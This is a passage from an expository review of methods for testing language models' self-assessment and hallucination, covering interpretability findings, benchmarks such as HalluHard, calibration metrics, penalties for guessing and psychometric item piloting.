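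The models' answers also didn't reliably reflect this signal. When Ferrando and colleagues asked questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. A tester who relied on such direct questions would underestimate the information in the model's internal activity.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in the company's chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant, and features for familiar people and topics suppress it. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked the same about an unknown person, Michael Batkin, it apologized and declined to answer because nothing suppressed the default. When the researchers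 artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

On this account, the model doesn't have to recognize that a name is unfamiliar to reject it, because it abstains unless something familiar prevents it. The evidence comes from selected examples, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also had to change the features by large amounts to see interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

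### Recognizing a name without knowing the fact

The same mechanism can cause a hallucination when a name is familiar but the model lacks the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of Lindsey's co-authors, the model answered that it couldn't confidently name one. Some "known answer" features were weakly active on the question about Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model abstain. Familiarity with the name had apparently switched off the default, as the familiarity account predicts.

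To avoid this mistake, a model needs a signal about the answer as well as one about the name. Ferrando and colleagues found a possible answer signal in an older chat model, Gemma 2B. When they compared random pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, this separate feature was stronger just before the wrong answer about 73% of the time. It was also active on text about undisclosed or unknown information. The 73% figure could partly reflect familiarity, because wrong answers are probably more often about less familiar names.

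Errors about familiar subjects are hard to detect from a model's internal activity. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The model might answer "Chicago" because its training text links Obama with Chicago, though he was born in Honolulu. (The paper's example of a correct answer from the same association, that Obama studied in Chicago, is also wrong; he taught there.)

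To classify each error, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, the error depended strongly on the name and they called it associated; otherwise they called it unassociated. The ranges in the table cover several detection methods, and the refusal rates come from separate attempts to train the model to refuse each type.

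| | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Pairs in which a detector distinguished the error from a correct answer | 48% to 69% | 86% to 93% |
| Refusal rate after training | 33% | 82% |

Associated errors resemble correct answers partly by definition, since the researchers selected those errors for their dependence on the name. But altering other parts of the model's activity, which played no role in the labelling, also affected both kinds of answer in similar ways. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) supports the finding with a theoretical argument that, for a broad class of simple models, no fixed confidence cut-off can catch errors caused by strong but misleading correlations in the training data.

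Among the least popular subjects, 1% of Llama's responses were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among the most popular, 14% were associated and 34% unassociated. An invented name should resemble an extremely unpopular subject, because the training text contains no facts to associate with it, unless parts of the name suggest some. A detector that performs well on invented names could therefore miss many errors about famous people. But even for the most popular subjects, unassociated errors, which were easier to detect, outnumbered associated ones by more than two to one.

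A question bank can separate knowledge of a name from knowledge of a fact by varying both. The last two question types in the table are difficult for a model that reacts only to names.

| Type | Example | Can an unfamiliar name alone prompt the model to abstain? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented name | When was the Ostrell Rodeo Hall of Fame founded? | Yes |
| Obscure real name | When was the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame founded? | Yes, even if the model knows the answer |
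| Famous name, obscure fact | In what year did Isaac Newton's mother die? | No |
| Famous name, invented work | When did Agatha Christie publish *The Lighthouse Inheritance*? | No |

The tester should also check whether a model knows what it claims to know, as the vocabulary researchers did for people. Suppose Models J and K each know the founding years of 48 of the 100 real halls. J claims to know 60 halls and gives the right year for 45 of them. K claims to know 90 and gives the right year for 47. When the tester makes them guess about the halls they didn't claim, J gets three more right and K gets one. K therefore claims more halls because it claims more readily, and it gives the right year for only 52% of the halls it claims, compared with 75% for J.

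### Are invented names too easy?

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, present evidence that models handle invented names better than obscure real ones, though most of their benchmark doesn't test this. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-up questions. In the first three fields, the models must cite sources, and an automated judge checks whether each source exists and supports the claim. For programming, the judge looks for invented packages and functions. Without web search, the average hallucination rate was 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.8% for the reasoning version of GPT-5.2. With search, the rates fell to 30.2% and 38.2%.

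These results also show a gap between naming a source and knowing what it contains. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 without search gave a faulty or nonexistent reference for 28.1% of its claims, but for 73.8% the source didn't fully support what the model attributed to it. Search reduced the first figure to 6.4% but the second only to 51.6%. The judge counted partial support as a failure, so the 73.8% and 51.6% include some minor errors.

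The high rates could mean that the models made things up or that the questions demanded unusual precision, so Fan and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 350 short questions. For art and research, they compared 50 invented artworks and 50 invented paper titles with equal numbers of obscure real ones. The real artworks came from lesser-known artists who exhibit in local galleries, and the real papers had fewer than 50 citations. They used the same question templates for invented and real items, such as questions about an artwork's dimensions or a paper's authors. In both fields, models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often on the obscure real ones.

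Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented item has no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure real one often has some. A model might then recognize the real item just enough to attempt an answer. Training could also reward guessing about real items, because those guesses are sometimes right.

The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't establish it. Even with the same templates, the invented and real names may not have been equally plausible. One invented artwork was "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte, while a real one was "Surface 6" by Abir Karmakar. If the invented titles sounded more contrived, models could have rejected them for their style. The other three fields, geography, history and science, had no matched real items, and the example from history is described as "extremely obscure or fabricated", so it's unclear how a model should respond.

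Jung and Gonen found a close correlation between abstention on invented names and on rare real ones. This is compatible with Fan and colleagues' finding that models abstained less often on the real names, because the correlation could be high even if every model showed that difference. The studies may also have sampled different degrees of rarity. A paper with 40 citations could appear online far more often than the rare concepts in PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen's benchmark.

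Even Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted many of PhantomBench's invented entities, so invented names aren't too easy for every model. Their main weakness is that a model can reject them without assessing whether it knows the answer. Reasoning may help with harder questions about obscure real items. In the HalluHard experiment, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning than without, especially on these items, but the two DeepSeek versions showed the opposite trend.

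A better test would ask for the same kind of obscure fact about invented names, real names with a few mentions online, real names with a few hundred, and famous names. The tester would first ask the model each question several times and keep only the questions it can't answer. If Fan and colleagues are right, models should abstain on most of the invented names and start to guess as soon as a name has some mentions online. A model that could tell whether it knew the fact, rather than just whether it recognized the name, would abstain about equally often at every level of exposure.

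## How should self-assessment be asked for and scored?

After writing the questions, a tester has to decide how the model should report its self-assessment and how to score those reports. Either decision can change the result, even if the model's knowledge stays the same.

### Five ways to ask

The table shows five ways to ask for self-assessment on a question such as "What is the capital of British Columbia?"

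| Method | Example instruction | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number before answering | "Don't answer yet. What is the probability that you would answer correctly?" | Whether the model can predict its success | A reasoning model may work out the answer first |
| Number after answering | "What is the probability that your answer is correct?" | How well the model judges a particular answer | Models use only a few favourite numbers |
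| Permission to abstain | "Answer, or say 'I don't know'." | Whether the model acts on doubt | The tester doesn't see the answer the model held back |
| Keep or withdraw | "Do you want to keep or withdraw your answer?" | Which of its own answers the model stands by | It shows one threshold, which nobody has stated |
| Bet | "If you bet, a right answer wins 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. Do you bet?" | Whether the model acts on doubt when it knows the stakes | The model may ignore the odds |

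Numerical confidence ratings give the most detail because a tester can use them to work out what would happen at any response threshold. But a model can report 30% confidence and still answer, so a tester who wants to know whether low confidence changes the model's behavior also needs one of the last three methods.

Asking the model to keep or withdraw an answer has an advantage over letting it abstain, because the tester sees an answer to every question. Suppose two models each abstain on 30 of 100 questions and get 50 of the other 70 right. When the tester makes them answer the remaining 30, one gets 3 right and the other gets 21. The first model abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong, while the second abstained almost at random, since it was right about 70% of the time on both sets of questions.

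Testers should ask for the probability of being correct rather than "confidence from 0 to 100", because a model guessing among four options could reasonably report either 0 or 25 as its confidence. They should also ask for predictions and later judgements in separate conversations, since a model that has just predicted 90% may repeat the number.

### The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested 20 models on 524 items in six tasks. On 452 items, the model chose an answer, then decided whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was correct. The method comes from a 1996 experiment by Koriat and Goldsmith, in which people answered questions and then chose which answers to volunteer. Cacioli's main measure is the withdraw delta:

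withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of correct answers withdrawn

Five models, four of them from Google's Gemini family, kept at least 95% of their answers whether or not the answers were right. DeepSeek R1 withdrew almost everything. Eight models had an average withdraw delta of at least 15 points, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 highest at 39.4. The other six fitted none of these patterns consistently. Moving the cut-offs between groups by five points reclassifies nine or ten of the 20 models.

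Sonnet's lead also depends on very few errors. Its withdraw delta was 93 points on a task about comparing numbers, but it got only two of the 88 items wrong. Without that task, its average would be about 26 points. Cacioli describes the rankings for accuracy and withdraw delta as largely inverted, but the correlation between the two measures was 0.16, which suggests almost no relation.

Like other differences between two shares, the withdraw delta changes with the response threshold. A model that withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its correct ones has a delta of 30 points. If its threshold for withdrawing rises, it might withdraw 7% of its wrong answers and 0.6% of its correct ones, which gives a delta of about 6 points but the same d′.

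On the remaining 72 items, models first chose whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline. A correct answer earned one point without a hint and half a point with one, and declining earned a quarter of a point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli concludes that they monitor their answers afterwards but don't regulate themselves beforehand. But a hint limits the score to half a point, so a model with a better than even chance of being right should answer directly. These two scored 0.91 and 0.84 out of 1 on the task, so answering directly was usually the sensible choice.

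The battery is more useful as an example of how to ask for self-assessment than as a source of questions. Most of its items test skills such as learning invented words or comparing numbers, and only eight test the limits of a model's knowledge. The bets add little because the published examples don't include odds.

### Four scores for the same answers

Researchers score numerical confidence in several ways, and each leaves something out. To compare them, suppose Model P judges 50 true statements and 50 false ones. It gets 40 of each right and gives either 90% or 60% confidence for each answer.

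| | Confidence 90% | Confidence 60% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Model P's score is (60 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.16 + 10 × 0.81 + 10 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.155. Lower scores are better, and a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right.

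Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Model P gives 70 answers with 90% confidence and gets 60 of them right (85.7%). It gives another 30 with 60% confidence and gets 20 right (66.7%). Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.7 × 0.043 + 0.3 × 0.067 = 0.05.

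AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the pairwise measure of sensitivity from the earlier examples. The curve plots the share of correct answers above each confidence cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it. Model P's answers form 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in 600 pairs, and the two are tied in 800. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (600 + 400) / 1,600 = 0.625.

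Meta-d′ accounts for how well the model does the task. Model P answers "true" to 80% of the true statements and 20% of the false ones, so its d′ for telling them apart is z(0.8) − z(0.2) = 1.68. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal respondent would need in order to produce the same confidence reports. An ideal respondent answers "true" or "false" depending on which side of a midpoint its evidence falls, and its confidence rises with the distance from that midpoint.

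Model P gives 90% confidence to 75% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Because it does equally well on true and false statements, meta-d′ (m) and the ideal respondent's cut-off for high confidence (k) follow from two equations, in which Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a share:

0.75 = Φ(m/2 − k) / Φ(m/2)

0.50 = Φ(−m/2 − k) / Φ(−m/2)

The solution is m = 1.22 and k = 0.49. The M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′, is 1.22 / 1.68 = 0.72. An ideal respondent with Model P's d′ would have given high confidence to only 38% of its wrong answers, so Model P's confidence ratings don't reflect all the information behind its answers. With more confidence levels or uneven answers, researchers estimate meta-d′ by computer.

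The next table adds two models that give the same answers as Model P. Model Q always reports 80%. Model R reports 100% where P reports 90%, and 99% where P reports 60%.

| Model | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Meta-d′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.155 | 0.050 | 0.625 | 1.22 | 0.72 |
| Q | 0.160 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0.198 | 0.197 | 0.625 | 1.22 | 0.72 |

ECE doesn't measure sensitivity, so Model Q gets a perfect score. ECE also depends on the bins. With a single bin from 50% to 100%, Model P's two errors would nearly cancel and its ECE would fall to 0.01. AUROC and meta-d′ don't measure the level of confidence, so Model R does as well as P even though a third of the answers it gives 99% confidence are wrong. The Brier score gets worse with either problem but doesn't show which one a model has. It also improves when a model gets more answers right.

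AUROC also tends to rise when a task becomes easier for a model, and the M-ratio corrects for this. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-option tasks. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9. DeepSeek judging the sentiment of sentences had a higher AUROC but a lower M-ratio than Mistral telling spoken sentences from written ones.

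Servajean and Servajean used at least 10,000 answers for each estimate of the M-ratio, far more than most question banks could supply. Researchers have also recently questioned whether the M-ratio is fully independent of accuracy and bias. Meta-d′ is also poorly suited to open questions. When a model gets a trap right less than half the time, d′ can be negative, which makes the M-ratio meaningless.

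### How the confidence scale changes the result

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence on different numerical scales. The questions came from three published sets covering academic subjects, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual 0–100 scale, each model's three most common answers made up 78–92% of its reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

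Changing the scale changed the M-ratio while accuracy stayed about the same:

| Model | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

All six models, and a seventh added for this comparison, did best on the 0–20 scale. On the 60–100 scale, 60 meant no confidence and 80 was the midpoint, but the models kept reporting numbers near the top. They also tended to report round numbers on scales with unusual endpoints. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's reports were multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's reports were well outside the range.

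These ratios aren't comparable with those of Servajean and Servajean, because Dai and Wang calculated d′ from confidence reports instead of from the answers. Their method may also exaggerate the effect of the scale. They rescaled every report to between 0 and 1 and counted it as high confidence if it was above a fixed cut-off, such as 0.9. On the 0–5 scale, only a 5 passes that cut-off. On the 0–100 scale, a report has to be at least 91, and on the 60–100 scale at least 97. A model that kept reporting 95 for the same answers would go from high to low confidence when the scale changed from 0–100 to 60–100.

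Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy when it reported 100 was only one point above its overall accuracy of 78%. In a single set of answers, this would limit its AUROC to about 0.57, but the paper reports 0.79. The published figures are averages over three question sets, which may explain part of the difference.

The case for a 0–20 scale is therefore weaker than the consistent results suggest. A tester should still use one scale throughout, look at which numbers the model reports, and repeat some items on a second scale to check whether the ranking of models depends on the scale.

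### Scores in a bank of mixed items

If a set contains only fabricated-entity items, every substantive answer, such as a founding year, is wrong, so AUROC and meta-d′ are undefined. ECE and the Brier score can still be computed, but if accuracy is zero, ECE is just the average confidence and the Brier score is the average squared confidence.

On ordinary questions, AUROC measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. On questions about invented halls, any year the model gives is wrong, so AUROC can be calculated only if "no such hall exists" counts as a correct answer. It then measures how well confidence separates these rejections from made-up years. The d′ for telling real names from invented ones measures a third ability.

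Pooling ordinary and fabricated-entity items can also inflate AUROC. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on 100 ordinary items and gets 60 right, then reports 30% on 100 fabricated-entity items and invents an answer to each. Its AUROC on the ordinary items is 0.5, because its confidence never varies. When the tester pools the items, each correct answer has higher confidence than the 100 invented answers and ties with the 40 ordinary errors, so the AUROC rises to (100 + 20) / 140 = 0.86. The increase reflects the model's ability to tell the two types of item apart, not an ability to tell which of its ordinary answers are wrong.

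| Measure | In a purely fabricated set | Can a tester compare it across item types? |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Undefined | Among ordinary, discipline-specific and trap items of similar difficulty |
| M-ratio | Undefined | Only among large two-option sets on which the model does clearly better than chance |
| ECE | Equals average confidence | Only at similar accuracy, which excludes fabricated-entity items |
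| Brier score | Equals average squared confidence | Only at similar accuracy, which excludes fabricated-entity items |
| Average confidence in wrong answers | Defined | Yes, if the model has to answer every item |
| Share of items with a wrong answer | Defined | Yes, but it also depends on how much the model knows |

The model has to answer every item because abstentions usually remove the wrong answers it is least sure of. If it abstains on half the items it would have gotten wrong in one item type and none in another, its average confidence in the remaining errors can't be compared between the two types.

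### Why tests that reward guessing matter

Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this teaches models to guess, because developers train and select models partly by their test scores, and a guess can raise a score but never lower it. If a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly, it scores 60 by abstaining on those others and about 64 by guessing, but guessing also produces about 36 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

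They propose to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score from answering of:

p − (1 − p) × L

To make answering worthwhile only when p is above a target confidence t, the tester sets this expression to zero at p = t. Then t = (1 − t) × L, which gives:

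L = t / (1 − t)

| Target confidence t | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for a confidence threshold of 0.75 as 2. AA-Omniscience subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, which is a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, so a model can expect to gain by answering when its confidence is above 50%.

A question bank that mixes real and invented subjects can use the same rule. With a penalty of 3, saying that an invented hall of fame doesn't exist earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and giving a founding year loses 3. For a real but obscure hall, the right year earns 1 point and denying that the hall exists loses 3. A model that denies everything would gain 100 points on 100 invented halls and lose 300 on 100 real ones.

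*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the paper, adds an experiment on SimpleQA. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means less than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right.

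Kalai and colleagues also had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. With the penalty stated, this improved the scores of all four models. Inconsistency was therefore a usable sign of error that the models hadn't fully acted on, as the threshold account predicts. Under ordinary scoring, the same method reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. The experiment doesn't show to what extent past scoring rules caused today's models to guess.

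Repeating the same questions at several values of t tests the threshold account more directly. The table gives invented results for two models on 100 questions. Model S has a usable signal of its own uncertainty and Model T has none.

| Target t | S: right | S: wrong | S: score | T: right | T: wrong | T: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 25 | 32 | 51 | 34 | 17 |
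| 0.75 | 50 | 10 | 20 | 36 | 24 | −36 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 2 | 17 | 21 | 14 | −105 |

As the target t rises, Model S stops giving mostly wrong answers, while Model T drops right and wrong answers at the same rate, so its accuracy stays at 60%. Model S also answers too readily. When t falls from 0.75 to 0.5, it answers 22 more questions and gets 7 of them (32%) right. It should have added only questions it had a 50% to 75% chance of getting right. Both parts of the threshold account therefore hold for Model S.

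If a model answers all 100 questions at every target, the test is inconclusive, because the model may be unable to tell which of its answers are right or may not be following the instruction. Also asking for numerical confidence helps distinguish these cases.

Models do respond to stakes in other settings. When Servajean and Servajean described one of two possible answers as risky, GPT-5 needed stronger evidence before choosing it in all three tasks, and the other two models usually did too. However, the models had no option to abstain.

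### When the answer format looks like a type of knowledge

A difference in answer format can make models seem to assess themselves better on one kind of knowledge than another. Ackerman's interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, describes a test called the Delegate Game. A model first answers all the questions alone. The test then shows it how well a fictional teammate does, and the model either answers each question or passes it to the teammate. A model that can predict which questions it will miss can raise the team's score by delegating those.

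In Ackerman's tests, models seemed to judge their reasoning better than their memory, largely because the reasoning questions were multiple-choice. Eight of 11 models raised the score by more than chance on GPQA, whose multiple-choice science questions require reasoning, but only two did so on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. When Ackerman turned the factual questions into multiple-choice ones, several of the models that had failed on them succeeded. The models also did much worse on the reasoning questions when he removed the options.

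Multiple-choice questions show the model the correct answer among the options and give it at least a 25% chance of guessing right. Ackerman found that some models had low team scores for reasons other than poor sensitivity. GPT-4o delegated too few questions, while two older Claude models delegated too many. Other models changed answers between the two rounds, more often from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

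To allow for this, Ackerman calculated the correlation between a model's choice to answer and whether it had been right in the first round. Most models showed some self-assessment in all four combinations of question and format, but the highest correlation was only 0.32. Contrary to the report, this correlation still depends partly on the model's threshold, since two models with the same ranking of questions can get different correlations if one delegates more. Some of the correlation may also come from visible features such as question length. A later paper, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), controlled for some of these features and still found that most models' decisions followed their earlier uncertainty, though the ability was limited and depended on context.

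A tester who asks discipline-specific questions in multiple-choice form and fabricated-entity questions in open form can't separate the effect of the item type from the effect of the format. The simplest remedy is to use one format for every item. If the bank needs both formats, the tester should ask some items of each type in both. Every multiple-choice item then needs a "no such thing exists" option, because including it only on the invented items would reveal which ones are invented.

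### Screening for uninformative responses

Before comparing models, a tester should check that their choices carry any information about individual answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, borrowed this step from clinical personality questionnaires, which check for people who answer in a fixed or distorted way. He applied six indices to the results from the battery. Four of them could disqualify a model outright:

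| Index | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers the model keeps | 95% or more |
| Share of correct answers it withdraws | 50% or more |
| Share it withdraws of the items that at least 85% of models keep | 50% or more |
| Excess of correct answers withdrawn over wrong ones withdrawn | Any excess |

The other two measure how often a model bets on wrong answers and how often it gives its more common response.

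Four of the 20 models failed. As a separate check, Cacioli calculated the correlation between keeping an answer and being right, a measure like Ackerman's. It was close to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.001), Gemma 1B (−0.031) and Qwen 80B Think (0.047), so their choices were almost useless for finding errors. Among the 16 models that passed, the average was 0.18, and 14 of the correlations were statistically significant. Even in those models, keeping an answer explained only about 3% of the variation in correctness.

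DeepSeek R1, the fourth model that failed, had a correlation of −0.80. It mostly withdrew correct answers and kept wrong ones, so its choices were informative but reversed. On about a third of all items, it withdrew an answer and also bet that the answer was correct. No other model did this on more than 0.6% of items. R1 may have misunderstood the instruction, or the scoring program may have parsed its replies incorrectly. The published table of its choices covers only 248 of the 524 items, so a tester should check the raw responses before drawing conclusions about R1's self-assessment.

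The cut-offs can also be wrong in both directions. When Cacioli tested them on eight artificial response patterns, one that kept a random 80% of answers passed, although it contained no information. The last rule in the table can fail in the opposite direction, because a model that responds at random will withdraw slightly more correct answers than wrong ones about half the time. Calculating the correlation directly, with a margin of error, is simpler and detects both problems.

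A model that fails the screen, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, may still have a usable signal but a very low threshold for keeping an answer. The tester can check by repeating the items with a stated penalty of 9 for keeping a wrong answer and, in a separate run, asking for a probability. If the model then withdraws mainly wrong answers, or gives them lower probabilities than right ones, it had a usable signal that the original keep-or-withdraw question didn't reveal.

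## How can a bank be checked with both people and models?

A wrong answer key, an ambiguous word or a question that everyone gets right can distort a comparison between models, and the person who wrote the question may not notice. Testers therefore have to screen their questions for these faults in a pilot, a trial run before the main test. The pilot needs both people and models, because each group exposes faults that the other doesn't.

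### The order of a pilot

1. Specialists answer each question without seeing the key, and the tester resolves any disagreement. Someone other than the writer repeats the searches for invented names.
2. About 60 people answer the items, give their confidence and comment on anything unclear.
3. Several models from different developers answer the same items in the same format. The model under test stays out.
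4. The tester keeps, repairs or drops each item.
5. New people, and models that took no part in the first trial, answer the revised bank.

The last step, a second trial, guards against keeping items that scored well by luck. Suppose 100 items all have a true correlation of 0.20 with the rest of the test, and a trial with 60 people estimates each correlation with some random error. The half with the higher estimates will average about 0.30, so a tester who keeps only that half will think the bank has improved. In a second trial, the average for those items will fall back to about 0.20. Running the same models again doesn't replace this step, since some models repeat their answers word for word.

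### Difficulty, item-rest correlation and reliability

An item's difficulty is the share of respondents who get it right, so a higher figure means an easier item. An item that nearly everyone gets right (a ceiling effect) or wrong (a floor effect) reveals little about differences between respondents.

The item-rest correlation shows whether people who do well on the other items also tend to get a given item right. The tester scores the item as 1 or 0 for each person and correlates those scores with people's totals on the other items. A clearly negative value often points to a wrong answer key, because the better-informed people appear to fail the item. The table gives invented results for 60 people and 12 models.

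| Item and key | People correct | Item-rest correlation | Models correct | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? (George Eliot) | 52% | 0.41 | 11 of 12 | Keep |
| What is the capital of British Columbia? (Victoria) | 35% | 0.05 | 9 of 12 | Keep: the key is certain and most errors are "Vancouver" |
| When was the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame founded? (2013) | 0% | Undefined | 4 of 12 | Keep as a control for models |
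| How many letters does the Hawaiian alphabet have? (13) | 40% | 0.03 | 6 of 12 | Repair: state whether the ʻokina, the sign for a glottal stop, counts |
| What is the capital of Australia? (Sydney) | 30% | −0.38 | 0 of 12 | Repair: the key is wrong |
| Which planet is nearest the Sun? (Mercury) | 98% | 0.04 | 12 of 12 | Drop |

A fixed rule, such as dropping every item with a correlation below 0.2, would delete the British Columbia question. Well-informed people can fall for a popular error as easily as anyone else, so a good trap may have almost no correlation with general knowledge. With 60 people, the correlation is also uncertain by about 0.25 either way. The tester should use these figures to choose which items to reread, then decide what to do with each item based on why its value is low. The tester should also calculate them separately for each type of item, because rejecting an invented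 name and remembering a capital are different skills.

Reliability is the consistency of the whole score. The most common measure for a single test is Cronbach's alpha:

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of total scores)

k is the number of items. Suppose a test has 20 items and half of the people get each one right. Each item then has a variance of 0.25, and the 20 variances sum to 5. If the total scores have a variance of 16, alpha is 20/19 × (1 − 5/16) = 0.72. If success on one item were unrelated to success on another, the total scores would have a variance of 5, and alpha would be 0.

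A high alpha means that the items measure knowledge consistently, but how well confidence predicts correct answers could still vary from one set of items to another. To check this, the tester can split the items at random into two halves, calculate each respondent's AUROC on each half, and see whether respondents who score high on one half also score high on the other.

### When an item is harder for one group

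Differential item functioning (DIF) means that an item is harder for one group than the group's overall ability predicts. If models get 80% of a bank right and people get 60%, that difference alone isn't DIF. But if models are much more likely to miss an item than people who do equally well on all the other items, something about that item affects the two groups differently.

Testers can detect this with logistic regression:

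log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × ability + b₂ × group + b₃ × ability × group

In this equation, p is the probability of a right answer, ability is the respondent's standardized score on the other items, and group is 0 for a person and 1 for a model. The tester fits the equation with ability alone, then adds the group term, then adds the product of the two. If the group term improves the fit by more than chance would, the item is easier for one group than for the other at the same ability. If the product improves the fit further, that difference changes with ability.

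For example, if b₀ is 0, b₁ is 1, b₂ is −1.5 and b₃ is 0, a person of average ability has a 50% chance of getting the item right, and a model of the same ability has an 18% chance. At one standard deviation above average, the chances are 73% for the person and 38% for the model.

An item flagged for DIF can be sound, though school examiners often treat DIF as a sign of unfairness. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) analysed 42,180 items from American school tests in English and mathematics. Many of the words that predicted DIF belonged to topics the designers had included on purpose. In a bank for self-assessment, a difference between people and models may be what the tester is looking for. If models miss changed-detail traps more often than equally able people do, dropping those items would hide a real weakness. The difference is a fault if it comes from something the item isn't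 supposed to measure, such as a published answer that the models have memorized or a diagram that only the people could see.

To tell these cases apart, the tester needs to find the cause of the gap. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* compared learners with six chatbots on a chemistry test and a university entrance exam, then had subject experts look for features that the flagged items shared. A tester can also rewrite an item without the suspected feature, and if the gap disappears, the feature caused it.

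The regression needs people and models of similar ability. If every model scores above 90% and every person below 70%, it can only extrapolate. Models from the same developer also tend to make the same mistakes, so 12 models provide less information than 12 independent respondents. At the usual 5% significance level, the regression will also flag about ten of 200 faultless items by chance.

A more basic problem is that the matching score may itself include many items that behave differently in the two groups. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared models' answers to the same questions in English and in other languages. On average, 48% of the school mathematics items and 32% of the academic exam items showed differential item functioning. Among these flagged items, the chance of a right answer shifted by roughly 38 percentage points. When so many items are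 affected, a tester has to match respondents on a smaller set of items that behave alike in both groups.

### A test that skipped its pilot

Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, gave eight models 78 items in five tasks, and used 30 of the items with 69 people. He set two reliability criteria before collecting the human data. In each task, pairs of people had to agree at least 90% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha had to be at least 0.25. This alpha is a different statistic from Cronbach's, and it corrects agreement for chance:

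alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

| Task | Agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on facts of varying difficulty | 83% | 0.66 |
| Knowledge boundary: can this question be answered? | 79% | 0.04 |
| Finding errors in arguments | 77% | 0.13 |
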